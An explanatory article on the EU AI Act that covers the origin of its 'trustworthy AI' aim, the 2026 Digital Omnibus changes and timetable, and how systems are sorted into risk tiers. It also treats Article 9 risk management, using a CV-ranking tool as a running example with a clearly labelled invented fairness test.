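# The EU AI Act: risk classification, technical documentation, accountability and the dispute over trustworthiness

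## The AI Act and how the word "trustworthy" entered it

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies and authorities in every member state directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. It sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses under strict conditions, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most software alone. Separate duties apply to the large models that many products now run on. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, the official introduction to the law, gives the law's aim as fostering "trustworthy AI in Europe".

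According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) signed the Act on 13 June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its duties were to start later. In 2026, the same legislators amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In EU usage, an "omnibus" is a law that changes several others at once.

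### A product-safety law for software

The Act follows a pattern that the EU has long used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set out in general terms what a product must achieve, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail. Before sale, the manufacturer checks the product against the requirements or pays an outside body to do so. After sale, national authorities monitor the market and can order a manufacturer to correct or withdraw a product. The European Commission says the AI Act sets "result-oriented requirements" and leaves the technical solutions to industry-driven standards and codes of practice.

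The Commission settled on this model early. In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the consultation paper that preceded the law, it proposed an "objective, prior conformity assessment" for high-risk applications and wanted to fit it into existing procedures for other products. It also recognised that product law suited AI poorly in some respects. Product law deals mainly with dangers present at the time of sale, whereas software changes with every update and some systems keep learning in use. EU safety law covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether software sold on its own counted as a product. Risks to fundamental rights also depend on context. A toy with a sharp edge is dangerous wherever it is used, but the same program for ranking job applicants may treat one employer's applicants fairly and another's unfairly.

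### Actors, systems and models

If a software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs and sells it to a retailer hiring shop staff, the Act calls the software company the provider and the retailer the deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. Both have duties, but the provider has more. This reasoning comes from the European Commission's White Paper, which held that each obligation should fall on the actor best placed to deal with the risk. Developers control how a system is built but have much less control once a customer is using it.

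An applicant judged by an AI system is neither its provider nor its deployer. Smuha and Morandini, in *Trustworthy AI through regulation?*, criticised the 2021 draft for imposing duties on companies while giving almost no rights to the people the systems judge. The final Act added a right to complain and, for certain decisions, a right to an explanation.

The Act also relies on several public and semi-public bodies. A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state designates to check high-risk systems before sale. A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks systems already on the market. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the European standards.

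SpringLex's *Article 1 Subject matter* reproduces the legal definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Duties attach when a system is placed on the market or put into service. "Placing on the market" is the first time anyone makes the system available in the Union. SpringLex (2024) defines "putting into service" as supply for first use, either to a deployer or for the maker's own use. Because the second definition includes own use, a retailer that wrote its own CV-ranking tool and never sold it would still be a provider, as well as a deployer.

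A model is different from a system. The CV-ranking tool may send each application to a large language model that another company trained, and people may also use the same model to write poems and debug code. Regulators can hardly classify such a model by its use, since it has no single use. The law therefore regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, explains. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and Council added one during the negotiations, and it covers the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral's products. A chatbot that can serve many purposes is a general-purpose AI *system*, a product with a model inside it. Ranking one CV can therefore involve a model provider, a system provider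 and a deployer, each with its own obligations under the law.

### Where "trustworthy" came from

The word is older than the law. In December 2018 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside experts that the Commission had appointed, published draft ethics guidelines, which drew more than 500 comments. The final version followed on 8 April 2019. In the summary given in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust: it respects the applicable law, it respects ethical principles and values, and it is robust both technically and in its social setting. On this definition a system could obey every law and still fall short. The group then listed seven requirements that a system should meet for anyone to deem it trustworthy:

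1. Human agency and oversight. People can make informed decisions, and someone supervises the system, whether by taking part in its decisions, by monitoring it or by keeping overall command.
2. Technical robustness and safety. The system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and there is a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance. Developers protect personal data and control its quality, its integrity and who has access to it.
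4. Transparency. People know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and can get an explanation suited to them.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities and involve those it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being. The system benefits all human beings, future generations included, and its makers consider the environment and other living beings.
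7. Accountability. Someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the algorithms and data, and people can obtain redress.

Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. A developer can measure accuracy, but it is much less clear what would show that a CV-ranking tool benefits future generations. The experts tried to make the requirements usable by drawing up an assessment list, a checklist with which developers and deployers assess themselves. More than 350 organisations took part in a trial in the second half of 2019, and the experts issued the final version in July 2020. The European Commission reported in the White Paper that, according to participants' feedback, existing law already reflected a number of the requirements, but in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission used that gap as one of its arguments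 for legislating.

The other argument was economic. "Trustworthiness is also a prerequisite for its uptake," the Commission wrote of digital technology, and it named lack of trust as a main factor holding AI back, without citing a study. It argued that a clear legal framework "would build trust among consumers and businesses in AI" and so speed up adoption. The White Paper does not separate the claim that rules will make AI systems more deserving of trust from the claim that people will respond by trusting them more, though either could be true without the other.

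The White Paper also brought the seven requirements closer to a specification. It proposed rules for high-risk applications on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with extra conditions for remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data. It covered fairness largely by calling for representative training data, and gave societal and environmental well-being no separate heading. The Commission proposed that recruitment tools should always count as high-risk. For applications that were not high-risk, it suggested a voluntary quality label that would let companies "signal that their AI-enabled products and services are trustworthy". Products would have to meet certain standardised benchmarks to earn the label, which made this the first proposal in this history to let a company earn the description "trustworthy"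 by passing a test.

The European Commission published its formal proposal on 21 April 2021, with voluntary codes of conduct in place of the label. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) presents the proposal as "a legal framework for trustworthy AI", whose rules should give people confidence that any use of AI is "safe and compliant with the law". This idea of trustworthiness is narrower than the expert group's. It keeps safety and legality, and includes respect for fundamental rights as part of legality, but no longer treats ethics as a separate condition. The seven requirements did inspire the duties for high-risk systems, as Smuha and Morandini observed. However, the word "trustworthy" was missing from the draft's opening article. That article, reproduced in a working document of the Council of the European Union (2021), lists the rules to follow without stating their purpose.

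Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023, later published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), were closer to the 2019 guidelines than either the Commission's draft or the eventual law. The European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, records a new aim of promoting the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI, and a set of general principles for all AI systems, whatever their risk. In the committee version that JD Supra describes, these principles appeared in a new Article 4a and closely followed the expert group's list, including social and environmental sustainability.

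The final Act kept the aim but dropped Article 4a. A new Article 4a has been in place since July 2026, but it concerns the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 1*, the official online text, the law's purpose is to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert group's work moved into the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties themselves. According to the European Commission's *Recital 7*, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. The seven requirements became "seven non-binding ethical principles" in *Recital 27* of artificialintelligenceact.eu's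 copy of the adopted text.

Recital 165 concerns systems below the high-risk level. If their makers voluntarily follow the Act's requirements, this "may lead to a larger uptake of ethical and trustworthy AI", as quoted in *Recital 165*, a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The legislators did not quite write that a system built to the requirements is trustworthy, and nothing in the articles establishes this. It is still the natural reading of the recital, and on that reading the only uncertainty is how many people will adopt such systems. Article 95, which DATUREX GmbH reproduces, mentions the guidelines only as material for voluntary codes.

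Article 3 of the Act, as amended, defines 70 terms, including "risk", "provider", "intended purpose" and "floating-point operation", but not "trustworthy". When the European Parliament and Council amended the article in 2026, they changed the definition of "safety component" and added two categories of company size, but did not define "trustworthy". An authority can therefore find that a CV-ranking tool breaches a particular requirement, but it has no legal test for whether the tool is trustworthy. Scholars disagree about whether meeting the requirements makes a system trustworthy.

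### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Act takes effect in stages. The dates below are those in force in December 2026.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans, on AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
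| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices |

Article 50 has one exception, which gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial. The European Commission counts the two new bans as one, so its list of prohibited practices has nine entries.

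Before the Omnibus, the Annex III duties were to start on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council say they postponed both because the technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late. These delays matter because of the Act's product-safety design. The Act states the required results and leaves the method to standards, so it is hard to obey until the standards exist, and its outside assessments can't take place without assessors. The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

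The European Parliament timeline dates the adoption of the Omnibus to 29 May 2026, but the Regulation records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

The Omnibus also softened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The legislators said they intended to ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection". It is hard to accept that the date changes meet this aim. Data-protection and equality law still cover people whose CVs a machine ranks in 2027, but those people will go sixteen months longer without the Act's additional safeguards.

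Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that one lawfully sold unit is enough to protect the whole type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that sells its CV-ranking tool to a single retailer in November 2027 can go on selling the same version to other private employers for years without meeting the duties. This gives providers a reason to sell early and change little afterwards, which may be difficult if they update their product every few weeks.

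## How a system is placed in a risk tier

A company finds its system's risk tier under the Act by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, not by calculating a score. Is the software an AI system? Does Article 5 ban what it does? Is it a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check? Does Annex III list its intended purpose, and if so, does an exception apply? Does Article 50 require disclosure? An AI system that fits none of these categories is subject to no tier-specific duties.

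The most detailed official guide to these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May after the Commission missed a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law-firm briefing, the public consultation was to last five weeks. The Commission's web page for the guidelines has the draft in three parts but no adopted version. Even an adopted version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

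Three products show how the questions work. The retailer's software supplier sells a tool that scores each applicant's suitability by comparing their CV with the job description, then shows the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter can open any CV and decides whom to interview. A rival sells a program that only converts CVs into a common layout. A lift manufacturer sells lifts with a built-in fault detector that analyses vibration and motor data.

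### AI systems and banned practices

Under the Act, an AI system must infer its outputs from its inputs. A CV-ranking tool that learned from past hiring decisions, or that sends each CV to a large language model, does this. A script that copies names and dates into fixed boxes, using only rules written by a programmer, probably does not. The European Commission stresses that the Act does not cover every automated decision-making system. A simple rule that rejects every applicant with a two-year gap in employment may therefore fall outside the Act, even though it affects applicants in much the same way as a rejection by an AI system.

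Article 5 then rules out some practices completely. The European Commission lists them as follows:

1. manipulating or deceiving people in harmful ways;
2. exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, in harmful ways;
3. social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly without justification;
4. predicting that an individual will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
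5. building facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage;
6. recognising emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
7. using biometric data to deduce protected characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation;
8. identifying people remotely in public places in real time for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions;
9. generating intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

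The two bans from the Omnibus, which share the last entry, work differently from most of the Act. A provider breaks them by selling a system for the banned purpose, or by selling one whose design makes such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without reasonable safeguards to prevent it. The maker of a general image generator can therefore break the bans even if it advertises the system only for harmless uses. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce the forbidden material. The European Parliament and Council limited the ban on intimate images to realistic depictions, so it does not cover cartoons. They also made allowances for police work and safety testing in the ban on abuse material.

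As described, none of the three products resembles anything on this list. The ranking tool could if its maker added a video interview and scored applicants on the emotions in their faces. A system that falls under an exception to a ban can still be high-risk. For example, Article 5 allows employers to use emotion recognition for safety reasons, but the European Commission puts such systems in the high-risk tier.

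### Safety components of regulated products

Article 6(1) concerns AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Annex I lists those laws, which cover products such as lifts, toys, medical devices, pressure equipment and vehicles. An AI system is high-risk under this article if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

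A component can qualify as a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission gives the example of household gas appliances. An AI system that makes combustion more efficient has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause a carbon monoxide leak or a fire. An AI system that schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure leads only to a cold room or a higher bill.

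The European Parliament and Council thought the original definition was unclear and risked drawing in too many systems. Through the Omnibus they specified that a component has a safety function only where its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. They also added three paragraphs to Article 6:

- Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
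- Paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.
- Paragraph 1c concerns the outside assessment. A product that needs one only because of other risks, such as radio interference, does not meet the condition.

The new definition is narrower, but few systems will leave the tier because of it. It still covers failure, and the Commission's May draft, though based on the old definition, had already interpreted "safety function" in nearly the same words. The change does give providers a firmer text to rely on.

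The tier of the lift's fault detector depends on which faults it checks for. Suppose it checks for worn brakes. The European Commission treats detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting that maintenance could hurt someone, so this detector has a safety purpose. Its failure may also endanger people, since a missed fault can leave the lift running in an unsafe state. EU lift law requires a notified body to take part in assessing new lifts, which satisfies the other condition, so the detector is high-risk. A detector that checked only for a broken cabin display would not be high-risk, provided that its own failure could not endanger anyone.

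On the Commission's reading, an AI system can be high-risk even if it is supplied as an add-on, a software update or a remote service. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by an outside body if it follows harmonised standards. The Commission holds that this choice changes the assessment procedure but not the system's risk tier.

For some products, a high-risk classification has little direct effect. Annex I has two sections, and the Act's detailed requirements apply directly only to products in Section A. For products in Section B, which includes aviation, the requirements must be introduced through the sector's own legislation. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B in 2026. An AI system that stops a factory robot when someone walks too close can still be high-risk under Article 6, but the corresponding requirements will be in machinery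 law. The Commission must write those requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

### The eight areas of Annex III

Software that is not part of a regulated product can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III groups the relevant uses into eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, categorisation by sensitive traits, emotion recognition |
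| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions, marking work, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring of workers |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance pricing, emergency calls |
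| Law enforcement | Assessing evidence, estimating the risk of reoffending |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Assessing risks posed by travellers, examining visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

Within these areas, only the listed uses count, and the list is exhaustive. A program that helps job-seekers improve their own CVs concerns employment, but the European Commission places it outside the list because the job-seeker controls it and the employer never sees its advice. A program that assesses the creditworthiness of companies is also outside, since the entry on credit covers only natural persons.

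The CV-ranking tool clearly falls within Annex III, which names systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates. One of the Commission's examples is almost the same product, a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and gives recruiters scores or a "top 5" list, which they may overrule. Their freedom to overrule it makes no difference at this step because, the Commission reasons, human involvement cannot change what the system is for. The Commission justifies the high-risk tier by pointing out that recruitment is the main way into the labour market, and that employers know far more about the job and the competition than applicants do.

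The provider defines a system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, which gives it considerable control over the tier. The European Commission tries to limit that control by reading all the material together. A clause in the terms of service that rules out recruitment does not count if the company's advertisements show recruiters using the product. If a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything, as chatbot makers often do, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. Customers can also change the purpose. A retailer that buys a general document-search program and sets it up to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties.

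### Four exceptions and the effect of profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system does at least one of four things:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** A program may check a lawyer's bar membership against the official register and report "confirmed" or "not confirmed". Scheduling interviews also qualifies.
- **It improves the result of a completed human activity.** A program may point out contradictions in a recruiter's finished report, but it may not replace the recruiter's conclusion with a different one.
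- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** An employer may audit last year's hiring for bias using anonymised records. The program may not replace or influence a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
- **It prepares for an assessment.** Indexing, searching and linking files are the standard examples.

All four exceptions are meant for systems that do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission wants providers to read them narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the year group each applicant has chosen can qualify, because someone else has set the categories and sorting by them takes no judgement. Software that marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify, because it evaluates them.

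A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exceptions. The Act borrows the term from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Predicting who will make a good employee is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be. The Commission gives the example of a program that looks for deviations from a company's usual hiring decisions and, in the process, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Looking for deviations could fit the exception for detecting patterns, but evaluating the recruiters is profiling, so the program is high-risk.

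The ranking tool is high-risk because no exemption applies. It evaluates each applicant individually, which is more than a procedural or preparatory task. It also uses personal data to judge suitability for work, which is profiling.

The CV converter, by contrast, is not high-risk. If it uses a trained model to recognise the parts of a CV, it is an AI system, and it does analyse job applications. But the Commission accepts that converting file formats, or assigning degrees to standard categories without weighting them, may count as a preparatory task. The converter also does not profile anyone, because it does not evaluate them.

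The converter is exempt only while it remains simple and separate. If its maker adds a line calling an applicant a "strong match", the program is evaluating candidates. If the software company builds the converter into its ranking tool, the European Commission assesses the combination as one system and the converter loses its exemption. Otherwise, a provider could claim the exemption by dividing a ranking tool into modules that each seem harmless. The Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents that carry out linked steps towards a high-risk purpose.

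### Disclosure under Article 50

Article 50 applies in addition to the other rules, so providers and deployers of high-risk systems can also have disclosure duties. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of generative systems must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Deployers must inform people they expose to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also disclose deepfakes and, in some cases, AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest.

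The ranking tool has no duties under Article 50 while it only produces scores for a recruiter. If its maker added a chatbot that asked applicants about their availability, Article 50 would apply on top of the high-risk duties. The converter is exempt from the marking duty, even if it runs on a generative model, as long as it doesn't change the substance of each CV, because Article 50 exempts standard editing. It therefore has no duties from any tier except the formalities of claiming an exception. The lift detector doesn't talk to passengers or generate content for them, so Article 50 adds nothing to its high-risk duties.

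### The provider classifies its own system

The provider assigns its own system to a tier before selling it or putting it into service, and a market surveillance authority may check the classification later. A provider that claims one of the four exceptions must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission expects the document to state the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers the system, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. Authorities can ask for the document at any time. If they find that a provider misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk rules, they can order the provider to comply and impose a penalty.

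The Omnibus kept the registration duty but deleted points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, section B, from the public entry. Point 7 required a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering its system not to be high-risk. Point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was available. The entry still gives the system's name, its intended purpose and the exception the provider relies on. Anyone can look up the CV converter and see that its maker calls it preparatory, but the entry no longer has to include the maker's reasons.

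The European Parliament and Council defend the shorter entry as more proportionate and point out that authorities can still request the full assessment. That answers the concern about official supervision, but applicants, journalists and competitors cannot request the assessment, and they might have been the first to notice a weak argument. The Commission encourages employers to check the database before they buy an AI system. They will learn which exception the provider claims but will have to ask the provider for the reasons. The shorter entry saves providers little, since they have to write the reasons down anyway.

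### How reliably people classify

Self-classification works only if competent people tend to reach the same answer, and an early study gave reason to doubt that they would. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in industry, assessed 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft law of the time. It placed 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% below it, and could not decide on the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Employment and critical infrastructure were among the hardest areas to classify.

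These figures predate the final Article 6(3) exceptions and any worked examples from the Commission. The sample was a selection of company systems, so the percentages are weak evidence about the whole market. The study also recorded how often appliedAI's assessors were unsure, which does not show how often independent assessors would disagree, because two people can each be certain and still choose different tiers. Measuring disagreement would require giving the same system descriptions to several assessors separately and comparing their answers.

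The Commission's examples should help with ordinary cases such as CV ranking, but one of them also shows how easy it is to confuse the exceptions. The Commission exempts a program that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database. It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites Article 6(3)(d), the exception for preparatory tasks. The program would be exempt under either exception.

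The Commission's passage on credit scoring is more troubling because its explanation and its example conflict. The Commission explains that sole traders count as natural persons in their commercial activity. Yet in its example, a system that scores the owner of a business that is not a separate legal entity does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A sole trader and the business are legally the same person, and a refused loan affects both. A careful provider could use the explanation to classify the system as high-risk, or the example to classify it as exempt. The Commission should choose one of these readings in the final guidelines.

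### Classifying by purpose instead of harm

A more basic objection is that Annex III classifies a system by its purpose, not by how much harm it does. The software company's ranking tool would still be high-risk even if the company could show that it treats applicants more fairly than the retailer's managers did. Suppose the converter regularly omits foreign degrees because it does not recognise their names. Applicants who trained abroad would look less qualified, and some would miss interviews. The converter's intended task would still be preparatory, and the European Commission allows no separate test of whether a system poses a significant risk once one of the four conditions applies. The maker might lose the exemption if an authority decided that the errors materially influenced decisions, but Article 6(3) is based on the system's intended task, which does not include the errors.

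Other rules in the Act depend on more than a system's purpose. The lift detector can be high-risk because of what would happen if it failed, regardless of what its maker intended it to do. The new ban on intimate images takes account of foreseeable misuse and missing safeguards. Legislators could have written a similar rule for employment software that made a program high-risk if its errors could make people miss out on interviews. That rule would cover the faulty converter, but it might also cover the interview scheduler, which can make someone miss an interview by sending the wrong time, and much other office software.

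The main argument for classifying systems by purpose is legal certainty. A provider has to know its duties before the first sale, when there is no record of harm to measure. Harm also depends on who uses the system, and a tier that changed with every customer would be hard to plan for or enforce. An authority can check a system's stated purpose in its instructions and advertising on the day it goes on sale. This is a good argument for using purpose to decide which providers must test their systems most thoroughly. It is less convincing as a reason to exempt other providers, because one that wrongly believes its system is harmless has no duty under the high-risk rules to find out.

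Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. When deciding whether to add a use, the Commission must consider, among other factors, any harm that type of system has already caused. The Commission can also remove uses and change the four exceptions, and it must review the list every year. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a separate Commission report examines whether the lists of high-risk and banned systems need updating.

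The Commission can use this power to add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Regulating a harmful use outside those areas would require a new law. The Commission also needs evidence, but providers of exempt systems have no duty under the high-risk rules to monitor how their products perform after sale. If the converter kept losing foreign degrees, the Commission would probably learn of it only after an applicant, an employer or a researcher noticed the pattern and reported it.

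## What a high-risk system must achieve, and how that can be tested

Because the CV-ranking tool is high-risk, its provider must meet certain requirements before selling it. Most of the requirements for the system itself are in Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of these articles sets a numerical minimum for performance. They do not apply to recruitment tools until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will interpret them.

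### The risk-management cycle

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 9 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page) requires a provider to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, deal with them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. Fundamental rights matter most for the CV-ranking tool, since a bad ranking injures nobody but can deny a suitable applicant a job because of her sex or origin.

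The provider starts by identifying the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks of using the system as intended. If the software company trained its tool on past hiring decisions, it can foresee that the tool may have learned to mark down career breaks, which are more common among women, or may misread CVs with unusual layouts.

The company then estimates how likely and how serious these harms are, and must also consider foreseeable misuse. For example, the instructions may tell recruiters to read beyond the top of the list, but a recruiter who has one afternoon to review 300 applications probably won't. After the sale, the company has to evaluate any further risks it finds through monitoring.

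The provider must first eliminate or reduce the risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design and development. Where it can't eliminate a risk, it must add controls as appropriate. It must also give deployers information and, if necessary, training. The provider therefore can't rely on a warning in the manual if it could have built a fix into the tool. It has to allow for what deployers are likely to know, and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The duty to consider under-18s matters if the retailer hires school pupils for Saturday shifts.

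Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It does not make the software company responsible for any prejudice the retailer's managers show in interviews.

Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". This requirement does not specify who makes the judgment. Since the provider runs the process, it judges first, and an authority may disagree later.

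The provider must also test the system, before sale at the latest, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of suitable applicants the tool overlooks, and a threshold is a limit on that quantity. Fixing both in advance prevents a provider from choosing a threshold to fit its test result. Under Article 9, the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, although harmonised standards may supply some of them.

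### An invented test of the ranking tool

The figures in this example are invented. The tool recommends every applicant who scores above a cut-off. The company collects 2,000 applications for shop jobs, half from men and half from women, and asks experienced recruiters to assess them without seeing the tool's scores. The recruiters consider 400 men and 400 women suitable.

Before the test, the company decides that the tool must classify at least 80% of applicants correctly, and that the share of suitable applicants it overlooks may differ between men and women by no more than 6 percentage points. The original tool fails the second requirement, so the engineers remove career breaks from the information it uses, retrain it and test it again on the same applications.

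| Invented results | Men, original tool | Women, original tool | Men, revised tool | Women, revised tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants overlooked, out of 400 | 80 (20%) | 160 (40%) | 100 (25%) | 120 (30%) |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended, out of 600 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| All applicants recommended, out of 1,000 | 380 (38%) | 270 (27%) | 370 (37%) | 340 (34%) |

The revised tool passes both tests. The gap in overlooked applicants falls from 20 points to 5, and accuracy falls from 83.5% to 82.5%. For every 2,000 applications, the retailer now interviews 40 more unsuitable people, and the tool overlooks 40 fewer suitable women but 20 more suitable men.

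Article 9 requires the company to have reduced the gap as far as technically feasible and to judge the remaining 5 points acceptable. It sets no limit that would make 5 points acceptable or 15 unacceptable. It also does not specify whether to use this gap or the difference in recommendation rates, which is only 3 points. Equality law applies separately, and a court could find unlawful discrimination even if the company had judged the risk acceptable.

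The choice of metric can decide whether a tool passes. Suppose the company had instead measured the share of recommended applicants who were suitable. For the original tool, that share is 84% for men and 89% for women. The gap is within 6 points and favours women, so the tool would have passed while overlooking twice as many suitable women as suitable men. A recruiter might prefer this metric because it shows how many interviews will be wasted. An authority could object that it does not suit a tool whose main danger is unfair exclusion, but would have to make that argument itself because no metric is prescribed.

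Suppose the company could buy 50,000 more CVs from people with career breaks for €2 million, and retraining on them would cut the gap from 5 points to 4. The purchase is technically feasible, but must the company make it?

### How much risk reduction is enough

The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), written while legislators were still negotiating, argued that this standard was unworkable and, though severe, would not make AI more trustworthy.

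Their evidence came from medical devices. EU law on these devices uses the same phrase but defines it as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The AI draft omitted the definition. In 2010 the Commission had objected to an international standard on medical-device risk because it allowed manufacturers to weigh costs. The standards body then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce every risk as far as possible, "without there being room for economic considerations".

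Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that the industry group for notified bodies reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document. These reactions show that the strict wording caused confusion and some concealment, but not how common either was. They also fit the argument, because every manufacturer stops reducing risk at some point, and a rule that forbids it to consider cost gives it a reason to hide why it stopped there.

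In practice, manufacturers show that they have done everything possible by using "state of the art" measures. This seems to mean roughly current good practice in the industry, so the industry largely decides for itself when it has done enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same to happen with AI. They noted that Google had announced it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI, which is a commercial reason rather than a judgement about the public interest.

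They preferred a standard of reasonableness, taken from the law of negligence. It weighs the likelihood of harm, its severity, the burden of a precaution and the precaution's effect on the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour would make driving safer but would make cars nearly useless. Reasonableness can also be the stricter standard, because a provider may have done everything feasible and still have a system too dangerous for the little good it does.

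To keep companies from giving their own costs too much weight, Fraser and Bello y Villarino proposed the test of "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this test, a company may generally refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Whether the company could refuse the €2 million purchase would then depend on how many women apply through the tool. Suppose the purchase lowers the share of suitable women overlooked from 30% to 29%. If a million women apply and 40% are suitable, it helps 4,000 of them, at €500 each. If only 10,000 apply, it helps 40, at €50,000 each. The company could hardly refuse in the first case, but would have a respectable argument for refusing in the second.

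The legislators changed the draft, but not entirely as Fraser and Bello y Villarino had hoped.

| Point in Article 9 | Commission's draft | Parliament's amendments | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
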